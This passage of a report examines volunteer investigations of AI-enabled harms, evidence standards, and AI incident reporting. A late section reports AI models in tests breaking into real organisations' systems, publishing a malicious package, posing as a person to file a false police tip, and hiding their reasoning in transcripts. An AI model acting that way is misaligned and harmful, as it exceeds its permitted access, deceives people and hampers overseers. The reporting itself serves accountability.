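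A right of reply is harder for volunteers to offer than for reporters. A message from a stranger may lead a guilty person to delete files or retaliate against the victim, and an innocent person may find it threatening. If the volunteers are only passing a name to the police, they can leave the questions to officers. If they intend to publish the name, they should first give the person enough detail and time to answer, then publish any reply with the accusation and not treat silence as evidence of guilt.

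On an open forum, anyone can post a name without prior review, and the accused may first learn of it from an abusive call. Moderators can enforce a ban on names, as Reddit's Providence forum largely did after the Brown shooting, but they usually act after a post has appeared. Forums are much better suited to collecting public material, such as old copies of a video, than to judging suspects.

Deepfake investigations need special care because many suspects are children, as the Korean police figures show. Korea's law on naming serious offenders excludes minors. A volunteer who publishes a pupil's name imposes a penalty the state has chosen not to impose on children, and classmates may work out who the victims are. Volunteers should never publish the name, school or class of a suspect who may be a minor. They can take the evidence to the police or a child-protection service, and a victim may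 also want to involve the school.

Corrections need to reach the people who saw the accusation, but they often spread less widely, as they did after the Boston bombing. A group that makes a mistake should put the correction at the top of the original post, leave it there, and tell the police and anyone else who received the name. Koo apologised on his own blog for listing the mother whose payments were not yet due, but the site that had shown her face sometimes had more than 70,000 visitors a day.

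## What volunteer findings are worth to police and courts

A volunteer who gives a name to the police rather than the public still has to persuade them to act on it. The evidence needed depends on how the finding would be used, and American law sets a different standard for each use. A detective may treat the finding as a lead, or use it to justify a warrant or a demand for data. If the case reaches trial, a judge decides whether jurors may see the finding, and the jurors decide what it proves.

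| Use | Who decides | Standard in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | An officer | None, beyond seeming worth a check |
| Grounds for a data request or warrant | A prosecutor, grand jury or judge | Relevance to an investigation for basic account details; probable cause for a search |
| Evidence at trial | A judge | Enough for a reasonable juror to find that the item is genuine, plus other rules such as those on hearsay |
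| Verdict | Jurors or a judge | Proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal case; more likely than not in most civil cases |

Probable cause means a fair probability that a search will turn up evidence of a crime, and even an anonymous accusation can help establish it. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an unsigned letter accusing a married couple of dealing drugs. The writer predicted that the husband would fly to Florida and drive the couple's car back. Officers confirmed that he had flown there and started driving north, and the Supreme Court upheld the search warrant that followed.

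In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Police found him there with a gun, but the court ruled the search illegal. Anyone could see the shirt, so describing it correctly didn't show that the caller knew about the gun. Volunteers can make the same mistake with a suspect's school, job and home town. Getting these details right shows that they have found a real person, but doesn't make it more likely that this person ran the account.

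### How a weak finding can restart a case

Suppose a victim has narrowed down who runs an anonymous account to five equally likely classmates. If the list is right, each has a 20% chance of being the culprit. No court would convict on that, and publishing the list would accuse at least four innocent people. But the police can ask the platform for the phone number behind the account, which may belong to one of the five or to someone else.

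In the United States, police can subpoena basic details such as an account's phone number without a suspect's name, as long as the records are relevant to an investigation. An exact account identifier and a well-preserved copy of the post with its time are therefore often more useful to them than a theory about who did it. At Pikesville High School, detectives started from the email account that had sent the cloned voice. Since 2024, Telegram's terms have required a judicial order confirming that the user is a suspect for such details, so Korean police need evidence to put before a judge.

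Speed matters too, because platforms delete connection logs. American police can send a provider a preservation request without going to court, and the provider must then keep the records for 90 days, extendable once, while police obtain the legal papers. A volunteer who reports an account within a week may therefore help more than one who names the culprit after the logs are gone.

The low standards at the early stages also let bad evidence through. In a federal case in Texas, a confidential informant gave prosecutors fabricated audiovisual material, and a grand jury indicted an innocent person. According to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, the government later dropped the charges without explanation, and the truth came out only when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026)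 notes that nobody has established whether AI made the material. Either way, the police should check what private investigators give them before using it against anyone.

### Making a capture that others can check

The best-known standard for this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the University of California, Berkeley. It divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. It mainly covers war crimes and human rights abuses, and it does not bind courts, but a volunteer could follow most of it.

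Victims most often lose evidence when collecting it. Many have only a phone screenshot, which is easy to dispute because anyone can change a web page's text in their own browser before taking one. A much better capture includes the whole page, its full web address, the time and time zone, the underlying code and the original image or sound files. It should also include the account's permanent identification number, if the platform has one, since users can change their display names.

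Police also sometimes fail to preserve original records. In 2007 a federal judge in Nebraska refused to admit a record of online chats that an undercover officer had copied and pasted into a word-processing document. The original files no longer existed, and the pasted version had gaps.

However, volunteers should not save everything they find. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, whatever the motive, and since 2024 South Korea has also punished possession of sexual deepfakes of adults. Someone who finds such images should write down the web address and time, and tell the police.

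The next step is to compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code also used in signed content credentials. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. If a file presented in court produces the code the volunteer recorded in March, it is the same file the volunteer had then.

A matching hash doesn't show that the web page ever looked like the capture, because a forger could edit a screenshot before hashing it. It also doesn't show who wrote the post. The date depends on the volunteer's own notes unless the volunteer sends the hash to someone else. Emailing it to a lawyer or police officer the same day shows that the file existed by then. A copy made independently by a second person or a public web archive is the best protection against a charge of forgery. A mismatch doesn't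 prove tampering, because many messaging apps compress pictures when sending them, which changes the hash.

Lawyers call the record of what happens to an item after collection its chain of custody. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* explains that the record should show where the item was at every moment until trial, who handled it and why. It says a court may admit evidence with an imperfect chain, but judges give more weight to evidence with a strong one. Volunteers can keep the original untouched, work on a copy and note each transfer. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol* is stricter, and warns that material collected or preserved with poor methods cannot reliably establish facts.

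Another person should also be able to repeat the reasoning, which requires a list of the volunteer's searches in order, including those that found nothing. Anyone with the photographs and access to the room could easily repeat Kim and her colleague's argument about the classroom seat. An investigator who says "I recognised his way of writing" would need to list the shared features and check how many other people had them.

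Finally, someone usually has to answer questions about how the page was captured. An anonymous volunteer can supply a lead, but a defendant's lawyer can't cross-examine them. Volunteers who might have to testify should consider early on that the accused may learn who they are. The police can often make their testimony unnecessary by capturing the page themselves while it is still online, or by obtaining the platform's own copy.

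### Authentication in American courts

Authentication means showing a court that an item is what its presenter says it is. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the presenter needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to agree. A victim who testifies that the messages are the ones she received will normally meet that standard, and the jurors then decide whether to believe her.

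Since 2017, two further rules have let a qualified person sign a certificate instead of testifying in person, if the other side has fair notice. Rule 902(13) covers records made by an electronic system that produces accurate results, such as a server log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which the certifier normally checks by comparing hashes. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that a Rule 902(13) certificate covers authenticity but leaves open whether the information is reliable.

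A platform's certificate does not identify who wrote a message. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), prosecutors offered Facebook chats in which a man had persuaded minors to send sexual pictures, along with a certificate from the company. A federal appeals court held that the certificate showed only that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times. The court upheld the conviction because other evidence, including the victims' testimony, tied the defendant to the account. Volunteers likewise have to distinguish an account from its operator.

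Platform records are much easier to use at trial than a volunteer's conclusions. In a letter reproduced by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the US Department of Justice noted that courts routinely admit access logs, file metadata and the contents of seized phones through witnesses who are not experts. A volunteer's claim that two accounts belong to the same man is an opinion, and the volunteer will usually need to qualify as an expert to give it in court. Jurors may still see the posts behind the claim and reach that conclusion themselves.

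### The Al-Werfalli warrant

On 15 August 2017 the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued a warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, an alleged commander in the Al-Saiqa Brigade, a Libyan armed unit. The warrant accused him of committing or ordering 33 murders in and around Benghazi. The case against him included seven videos. *And So It Begins… Social Media Evidence In An ICC Arrest Warrant* (Opinio Juris, 2017) describes one in which he speaks to the camera and sweeps his raised left hand towards the ground, and two men then shoot the people kneeling in front of them.

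ICC Forum's *The Cyber Evidence Question* describes the warrant as the court's first to rely significantly on material from social media. The ICC (2017) also listed witness interviews, internal orders and reports by outside organisations, so 9BR Chambers' *Social Media Content Used as Evidence in ICC Arrest Warrant* goes too far in calling the warrant "based entirely" on social media material. Some of the posts came from the brigade's own media centre, which makes forgery by outsiders less likely.

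The judges who issued the warrant for Al-Werfalli's arrest did not explain how anyone had verified the videos. They needed only reasonable grounds to believe that he had committed the crimes. The videos were never tested against the stricter standard of a trial, because gunmen killed him in Benghazi in 2021. The case is good evidence that online video can support an arrest warrant alongside witnesses, but it doesn't show much about volunteers, since professional investigators built it.

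### Prosecutions after the Capitol attack

Volunteers played a clearer part after the attack on the US Capitol. Daniel Rodriguez drove a stun gun into the neck of police officer Michael Fanone. Online volunteers identified him from footage, and HuffPost published his name in February 2021, about a month before his arrest. He then admitted the assault in a recorded interview with FBI agents, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to more than 12 years in prison.

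The volunteers identified Rodriguez correctly, but he confessed, so nobody had to prove it with their evidence. By January 2025 about 1,000 of the roughly 1,600 people charged over the Capitol attack had pleaded guilty, so trials tested only a minority of the identifications. President Trump pardoned most of the defendants later that month, but the pardons don't show whether investigators had found the right people.

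In the Capitol cases, agents typically checked a tip against driving licence photographs, phone records or someone who knew the suspect. They could also compare clips that volunteers found online with hours of security and body-camera footage from the same place. Police can't check a deepfake this way, because no other camera recorded what it shows. The Capitol cases are therefore strong evidence that police can turn volunteers' tips into convictions, but weak evidence that they could do so as often with anonymous accounts.

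### What judges and jurors make of online evidence

Researchers at Swansea University have studied what happens when such material reaches a trial. In September 2023 their TRUE project staged a fictional criminal trial about a real video of an airstrike in Yemen and recorded mock jurors' deliberations, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*. The video had appeared on Twitter, and Bellingcat had verified it. The defence mainly argued that nobody knew who had filmed it, so nobody could question that person, according to Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial*.

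The chapter *Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence* combines a fictional jury trial with interviews with international judges. The jurors and judges both wanted corroboration and considered whether the source might be biased. They valued expert testimony, but it was unclear who counts as an expert in such a new field. GLAN's *Mock Hearings* describes a separate mock hearing in which three Bellingcat staff members appeared as expert witnesses. An unpaid hobbyist with the same skills would probably find it harder to convince a court of their expertise.

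Jurors need corroboration because they can't rely on their own judgment to spot AI-generated material. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text into real and AI-generated. Participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). Legal training did not help, and people were most confident about the type of material they judged least accurately.

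Participants tended to accept fake images and audio as real and to dismiss real video and text as fake. The tendency to dismiss real text is a concern for harassment victims, whose best evidence is often a series of messages. However, participants had only the items themselves to judge, whereas jurors also hear witnesses and see records.

### Undercover work and leaked data

Volunteers sometimes get evidence in ways the police could not lawfully use. Courts in the United States, Germany and South Korea often admit it anyway, because the strictest rules on gathering evidence bind the state. A volunteer who broke the law to get evidence may still be prosecuted.

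The leading US examples involve a hacker who called himself "Unknownuser". Around 2000 he hid a program in images on an online forum for child abuse material, searched the computers of men who downloaded it and sent what he found to the police. In 2003, two federal appeals courts allowed prosecutors to use the results, in *United States v. Steiger* and *United States v. Jarrett*. In *Jarrett*, an FBI agent had exchanged friendly emails with the hacker, but only after the search, so the court did not treat him as the government's agent. Congress has barred illegally intercepted phone calls from evidence, even if a private person intercepted them.

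American courts have also convicted many people after volunteers posed as children in chat rooms. The best-known group, Perverted-Justice, claimed more than 600 convictions. Its targets often supplied a phone number or came to a meeting, which identified them.

German courts weigh the public interest in solving a crime against the privacy of the person concerned. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court let stand a warrant to search a couple's home for evidence of tax evasion. The warrant rested on customer data that German intelligence had bought after an informant stole it from a bank in Liechtenstein. The informant was a private person, and the data concerned bank business rather than intimate life. In 1973 the same court had barred investigators from using a secret tape of a private conversation about a property sale, although it left room for such tapes in cases of serious crime. Saved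 chat messages fall somewhere between the bank data and the secret tape.

South Korean courts similarly weigh whether to admit evidence that a private person obtained unlawfully. In a 2013 election case, the Supreme Court admitted an email taken without authority from a city's internal system. But a statute excludes secret recordings of other people's private conversations. In January 2024 the court applied it to a recording of a teacher's alleged verbal abuse, which a parent had made by hiding a recorder in a child's school bag. A person who joins a chat room and saves the messages takes part in the conversation, so the exclusion probably would not cover what Won Eun-ji saw in the Telegram room. Her evidence was easier to use in any case, because the police were present when the suspect's phone rang.

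### AI output as evidence

Volunteers increasingly use AI in their investigations, and courts are suspicious of the results. In a 2024 murder trial in Washington state, the defence offered a phone video that it had sharpened with AI software. The judge excluded it because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method. Courts would presumably also exclude the sharpened pictures of the officers in Nairobi and Minneapolis.

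Proposed federal Rule 707 would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same output from a person would count as expert opinion. Furman's example is a face-recognition result presented by someone who only "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. Most volunteers who use a face search or an AI detector are in that position. Whoever offers the result would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied, and would ordinarily need an expert to do so. The rule would apply at trial, so police could still use the result as a lead.

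The Justice Department opposes proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, arguing that courts already handle machine output well and that a shrewd lawyer could use the rule to challenge even simple recordings. Supporters such as the American Civil Liberties Union reply that prosecutors are already offering AI results without experts. The committee declined to advance the rule in May 2026 and rewrote it for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November officials were moving slowly toward shelving the wider AI project.

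### When genuine evidence is called fake

The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), but has not proposed it. A party who claims that AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. The side offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the usual one.

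Suppose a woman offers as evidence a voicemail in which her former partner threatens her, and he says that AI made it. Today her testimony that she received the message and knows his voice would normally be enough to put it before the jury. Under the draft, his denial alone would not change that. But if he produced hospital records showing that he was under anaesthetic at the time, she would need stronger evidence than her recognition of his voice, because a good clone could fool her. The phone company's call record might be enough.

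The draft protects people from fabricated recordings that jurors can't detect, and it stops defendants from putting a victim to great expense just by calling a recording fake. But a defendant with money could hire an expert to raise a doubt, and the victim might have to pay another expert to answer it.

Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026, only 15 had faced a claim that a recording or picture was a deepfake. Esquire Solutions reports that 82% of the others would require some initial showing before looking into such a claim, which is close to what the draft would require. Brinsa notes that the survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned and left out state courts, where a Virginia judge has called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

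Liars can benefit from claiming that real evidence is fake, an advantage scholars call the liar's dividend. American judges can already limit this advantage. Furman cites a case in which an appeals court approved excluding a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In Canada, an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected an unsupported claim that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage, according to Lee (2026) in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. Ontario is drafting civil rules on deepfakes and AI-generated evidence, according to Wilbur (2026) in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

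Volunteers are more exposed than the police to claims that their evidence is fabricated, because they often have a motive to help the victim and nobody supervises how they store their files. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the American committee, has suggested that facts supporting such a claim could include odd metadata, a missing original file, gaps in the record of handling and the presenter's known use of generative AI tools. A victim who forwards a threatening voice message through an app and then deletes the original could give the sender two of those arguments.

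## What role volunteer findings should have in AI incident reporting

Few volunteer findings will reach a courtroom, but they can still be useful as records of harm. A record that names no suspect needs much less proof than a verdict. AI incident reporting collects accounts of harm and near harm so that developers can avoid repeating a failure or officials can hold someone responsible for it. A few laws require companies to report certain incidents to the authorities, and anyone can submit a report to a public database such as the AI Incident Database (AIID).

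### What companies have to report

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main legal definitions of AI incidents. Under the European Union's AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 covers developers of the most capable "frontier" models. Its definition is narrower and mainly concerns deaths and injuries, harm from catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their own developer. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition.

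| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
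| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | From 2027 |

An EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates. The Article 55 duty for general-purpose models still applies.

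These deadlines generally run from when the company learns of the incident. A failure recorded in an unread log does not start the deadline, but a volunteer who sends the company a well-documented account may do so.

The laws leave out most of the harms that volunteers investigate. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that the European definition excludes many harms that most people would call serious, and that the authorities do not have to publish the reports they receive. California's law would not cover a teacher whose pupil made fake nudes of her. In Europe, her case might count as a breach of fundamental rights if the pupil had used one of the largest general-purpose models, but the maker of a small face-swapping app would probably have no duty to report it.

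### What individuals can report to an authority

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work. The complainant gets no right to an investigation, the company's records or compensation, and must allege a breach of the Act, not just a harm. While the duties for high-risk systems are on hold, people complaining about those systems have few breaches to allege.

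SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to let the public report critical safety incidents, but this covers only the same narrowly defined incidents that companies must report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that 2023 rules in China require generative AI services to set up channels for user complaints and to report illegal content to the government. Users there complain to the company, which may itself be at fault.

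### How the AI Incident Database treats a volunteer's finding

In 2018, the engineer Sean McGregor began the work that became the AI Incident Database, which he modeled on aviation accident records. Anyone can submit a source, such as a news article, a court filing or a blog post. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope.

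The current rules are in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), whose second version is dated 1 October. The database records publicly documented allegations and does not judge every factual claim. To qualify as an incident, a submission has to pass five tests:

1. It describes a specific event.
2. It establishes that an AI system was involved, even if nobody knows which model.
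3. The AI system helped to cause the harm, which editors check with the but-for test.
4. Somebody or something suffered harm, or came close to it for reasons outside the system's own safeguards.
5. At least one source supports the essential facts.

A volunteer's complaint that "pupils at our school keep getting deepfakes" would fail the first test. It could pass all five if it included a date, a victim and a description of one image, even if nobody had identified the culprit.

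Editors also need a main source for each new incident, and the guide ranks the options. Official documents such as court filings and company disclosures come first, followed by independent reports with clear sourcing, then specialised or local sources with unique facts. A first-hand social media post comes fourth, and is acceptable only if it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it. Most volunteer findings start out in this fourth group.

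The ranking makes sense, but a weak claim can move up it without any new evidence. If a newspaper repeats a volunteer's accusation without checking it, the claim now has a source in the second rank. The guide warns editors against articles that rewrite other outlets' work and add no reporting, but these take time to spot.

Editors use words such as "allegedly" and "reportedly" for disputed claims, but can state an admission or a regulator's formal finding directly. A detection program's output may not be enough to state as fact that a picture is AI-generated. Editors are not allowed to guess the developer from a picture's visual style, and if nobody knows who used the system, they can enter a role such as "deepfake creators". If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors should revise the record or remove it.

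The guide also lists situations in which an editor should stop and consult the detailed rules, including contested attribution, an incomplete source, a disputed date and the possible naming of a minor. A volunteer's report on a school deepfake could easily involve all four.

These rules protect people from some careless accusations, but a reader can't tell from "allegedly" whether the evidence makes a claim 95% likely or 30% likely. Some of the database's records use a better set of labels. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a classification of technical causes that marks each entry as "known" or "potential" and attaches the supporting text. At that time it covered 188 of more than 750 incidents.

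### Gaps in the public record

The AIID depends heavily on the press. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that, as of May 2024, The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times had supplied the most reports. All of the leading sources publish in English. If no newspaper has covered a private victim's case, the victim can get it into the database by posting about it publicly, but many victims of sexual deepfakes would not want to do that.

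Agarwal and Nene also found that seven submitters accounted for 462 of the 657 incidents, more than 70%. One of the seven is "Anonymous", which has 96 incidents and could be one person or many. Another is a different incident database. The six named submitters account for 366 incidents, or 56%.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied the 962 incidents in the AIID as of March 2025 and found that most submitters had sent a single report, while the most active were current or former AIID editors. This concentration shows that a few people choose most of what enters the database, but not who did the investigations behind it, since submitters mainly file articles that other people wrote. The public makes little use of this channel, even though it has been open for years.

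Companies make even less use of it. Since 2023 the AIID's editors have marked official responses from the developers and deployers involved. Richards and colleagues found responses for only 5.8% of new incidents, and none seemed to come directly from a developer or deployer. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor, the database's founder, blames fear of lawsuits, because a claimant's lawyer would want an honest internal account of what went wrong. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, where they already have working arrangements for sharing data. In June 2026 members of the US Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, that would define types of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting.

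Incident counts are also hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But they estimated that those 12 records described between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm, because some records covered many people. A rising count can reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporting. If a volunteer group doubled its submissions next year, the count would rise even if AI had become no more dangerous.

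Even a strict legal duty to report would leave some links in an attribution unknown. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to an editor, such as those in a private log, from facts that nobody can recover, such as those in a deleted log. They add that no record can directly show the answer to the but-for test.

### What outsiders saw of the AI companies' 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during a test, several of its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. It had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet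 access. The earliest incident dated from April.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In the most visible incident, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic security removed it.

Outsiders who studied the package and the account that published it would have had good reason to blame a human criminal, since people regularly publish malicious packages. Nothing public showed that a model had done it, which model it was, who was running it or what task it had. Those facts came from Anthropic's transcripts. A volunteer who tried to trace the account would probably have found nothing, or might have found an innocent person with a similar username.

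The companies' logs have limits too. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that Anthropic relied on transcripts that include the models' own commentary to reconstruct the incidents, and that the company's earlier research found that models "very often hide their true thought processes". A transcript is therefore strong evidence of which commands a model ran but weaker evidence of why.

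Officials have also struggled to get information. The office of US Representative Casar published a follow-up letter asking Anthropic again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July and whether anyone had collected and reviewed the network logs. The company's first reply had not addressed this. Anthropic did say that it was discussing an outside review in which METR, an independent evaluator, would have access to all the transcripts.

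In another case, the police already had the evidence but could not have known that an AI had written it. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Landymore (2026) reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the model had posed as a person who might have information about a case. The police marked the tip as spam.

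Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Volunteers could not have shortened it, because tips are private and this one looked like any other junk tip.

In all of these cases the explanation came from inside a company. This is some evidence that outsiders can do little about agents that a company runs itself, but the sample is biased, since people learn about such incidents mainly when the company discloses them. If a volunteer correctly suspected a model and the company never looked, the case would not appear in any list. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

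### Four possible roles

Authorities could give volunteers no formal role, which is roughly the position in most countries now. The case for this is that nobody has measured how often volunteers are right when they investigate AI-enabled harms, and that officials answer to courts for their mistakes while volunteers usually don't. But volunteers would still investigate, and publication would be their main way of getting attention. Publication is fast, but this arrangement is the least fair of the four to the person accused.

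A modest improvement would be for officials to accept volunteers' findings as tips and promise nothing more. They would check each tip before acting on it and keep the suspect's name private. The weakness is that a volunteer who gets no reply to three careful reports may reasonably conclude that nobody reads them, and post the name online. Volunteers also wouldn't learn which of their findings were wrong, so they couldn't improve.

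The third possibility is a recognised channel for reports from the public. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed this in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Its hybrid model combines mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people and groups with no legal duty to report, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. An independent agency would investigate the significant incidents. CSET studied reporting in health care, transport and cybersecurity and concluded that each kind of report is inadequate alone. Voluntary reporting in health care, for example, missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared.

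Other industries give some idea of what extra reporters add. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported to the aviation regulator. Most reports arrive through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added details to another 7%. In a hospital emergency department, staff identified most incidents, and patients and their families helped find others. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud-based AI services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. These cases are good evidence that one set of observers misses incidents, but only indirect evidence that unpaid investigators would catch them, because air traffic staff are professionals and the people in the cloud study may well have been engineers or paying customers.

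Accuracy would depend on what the channel accepted. If the form kept suspects' names in a separate, confidential section, staff could publish descriptions of harm without spreading the names. Speed would depend on staffing, and the channel would attract junk reports. The Philadelphia tip shows that AI agents can fill in official forms without anyone intending it, and people could deliberately use agents to submit thousands of reports. The channel would at least need a way to confirm that a reporter is a real person who will answer questions.

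The purposes of incident reporting also conflict. Wei and Heim found that systems designed for learning and systems designed for accountability tend to need opposite rules, because companies report their own mistakes more freely when they don't expect a fine. McGregor wants a blameless culture like aviation's, but a victim who reports a deepfake usually, and rightly, wants someone held responsible. It is therefore better to keep the public's channel separate from any scheme under which companies voluntarily report their own mistakes.

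The last possibility is to give trusted groups privileges that ordinary members of the public don't get. The EU's Digital Services Act already does something similar for illegal content. National regulators can appoint organisations as "trusted flaggers", and online platforms must give their notices priority. The organisations have to show expertise and independence from the platforms, and can lose the status if too many of their notices are inaccurate.

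An office could confirm many more cases by giving some of its time to reports from established volunteer groups. Suppose it can check 100 reports a month, and that 20% of reports from the general public turn out to be right, against 80% of those from an established group. If the office checks only the public's reports, it confirms 20 cases. If it checks 50 of each, it confirms 50. It should still check some of the public's reports, because otherwise victims with no group behind them would never have their cases examined.

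Such a group might get a right to a reply or a right to data. With a right to a reply, the group could send a company the content, the time and the account, and the company would have to preserve its logs and say within a set period whether they show that its model was involved. The company would not identify the user to the group. This would help establish whether AI was involved and, if so, which model.

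A right to data would give volunteers the logs themselves, which might show who operated an agent and what the operator told it to do. But the logs may also contain the private messages of people who have done nothing wrong, and a volunteer with access to them would have something close to police powers without a judge's approval. Ezell and colleagues suggest a better approach, which separates the information an incident report should contain from more sensitive records that a company should keep and give to investigators on request. Volunteers could ask the questions, but only an authority, or a reviewer with a formal agreement like the one Anthropic has discussed with METR, would see the logs.

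A company's reply would not always be right. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents now known. If a company's search finds a real match 75% of the time and never reports a false one, a volunteer's suspicion that was 50% likely to be correct is still 20% likely to be correct after the company reports finding nothing. Searching for one message at a known time is much easier than searching 141,006 test runs, so a company answering a specific question should find a real match more than 75% of the time. The volunteer could also have asked the wrong company, or the operator may have used several, as the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh claimed to have done.

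A right to a reply would also give volunteer groups the track record they now lack. If companies and authorities had to answer a group's findings, regulators could see how often the group was right and use that to decide whether to trust it. A citizen channel open to everyone, with a right to a reply for groups that have earned it, therefore seems more accurate and fairer than the other arrangements. It would be slower than posting a name online, but much of the speed of a public accusation comes from skipping the checks that protect innocent people.

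### A sample record

A useful record should show how firmly the evidence supports each link in the attribution. The table below does this for the Philadelphia tip. "Known" means independent sources agree, or the party in control has admitted something it had no reason to invent. "Estimated" means the evidence favours one answer, and the record gives a probability. "Unknown" means any answer would be a guess. The probabilities are illustrative judgments.

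| Link | What the police could tell in July | After Anthropic's disclosure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | Unknown | Known | Anthropic's admission, which matches a tip the police received |
| Model or tool | Unknown | Known: Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic's admission |
| Account or site | Known: the police website's tip form | Known | Police records |
| Operator | Unknown | Known: Anthropic, during a test | Anthropic's admission |
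| Direction | Unknown | Estimated: 95% that nobody ordered a false tip | Anthropic's description of the task |
| Causation | Unknown | Estimated: 99% that nobody would have sent this tip without the model | No sign that anyone else planned to send it |
| Legal responsibility | Unknown | Unknown | No reported ruling |

In July the case would have failed the AIID's second test because nothing connected the tip with AI. By October the first four links were known, and an editor could describe the act without "allegedly". Direction remains an estimate because it depends on one company's account of its own test, although it is hard to see why an employee would have ordered a false murder tip. Causation can only be an estimate, for the reason Paeth and colleagues give. An editor might still doubt that an unused tip did enough harm to qualify.

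A record that began with a volunteer's finding would usually have more gaps. For a deepfake at a school, it might give a 90% probability that AI was involved, list the account as known, and give a 60% probability that the suspected operator ran it. The public version should leave out anything that identifies the operator, while the authority would receive the name, the evidence and the probability. Every entry should include a date and the evidence that would change it, such as the platform's sign-up records.

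If the police then ruled out the suspect, the editor would change the operator to "unknown" and date the correction. The entries on AI involvement and the account could stay unless they relied on the same evidence.
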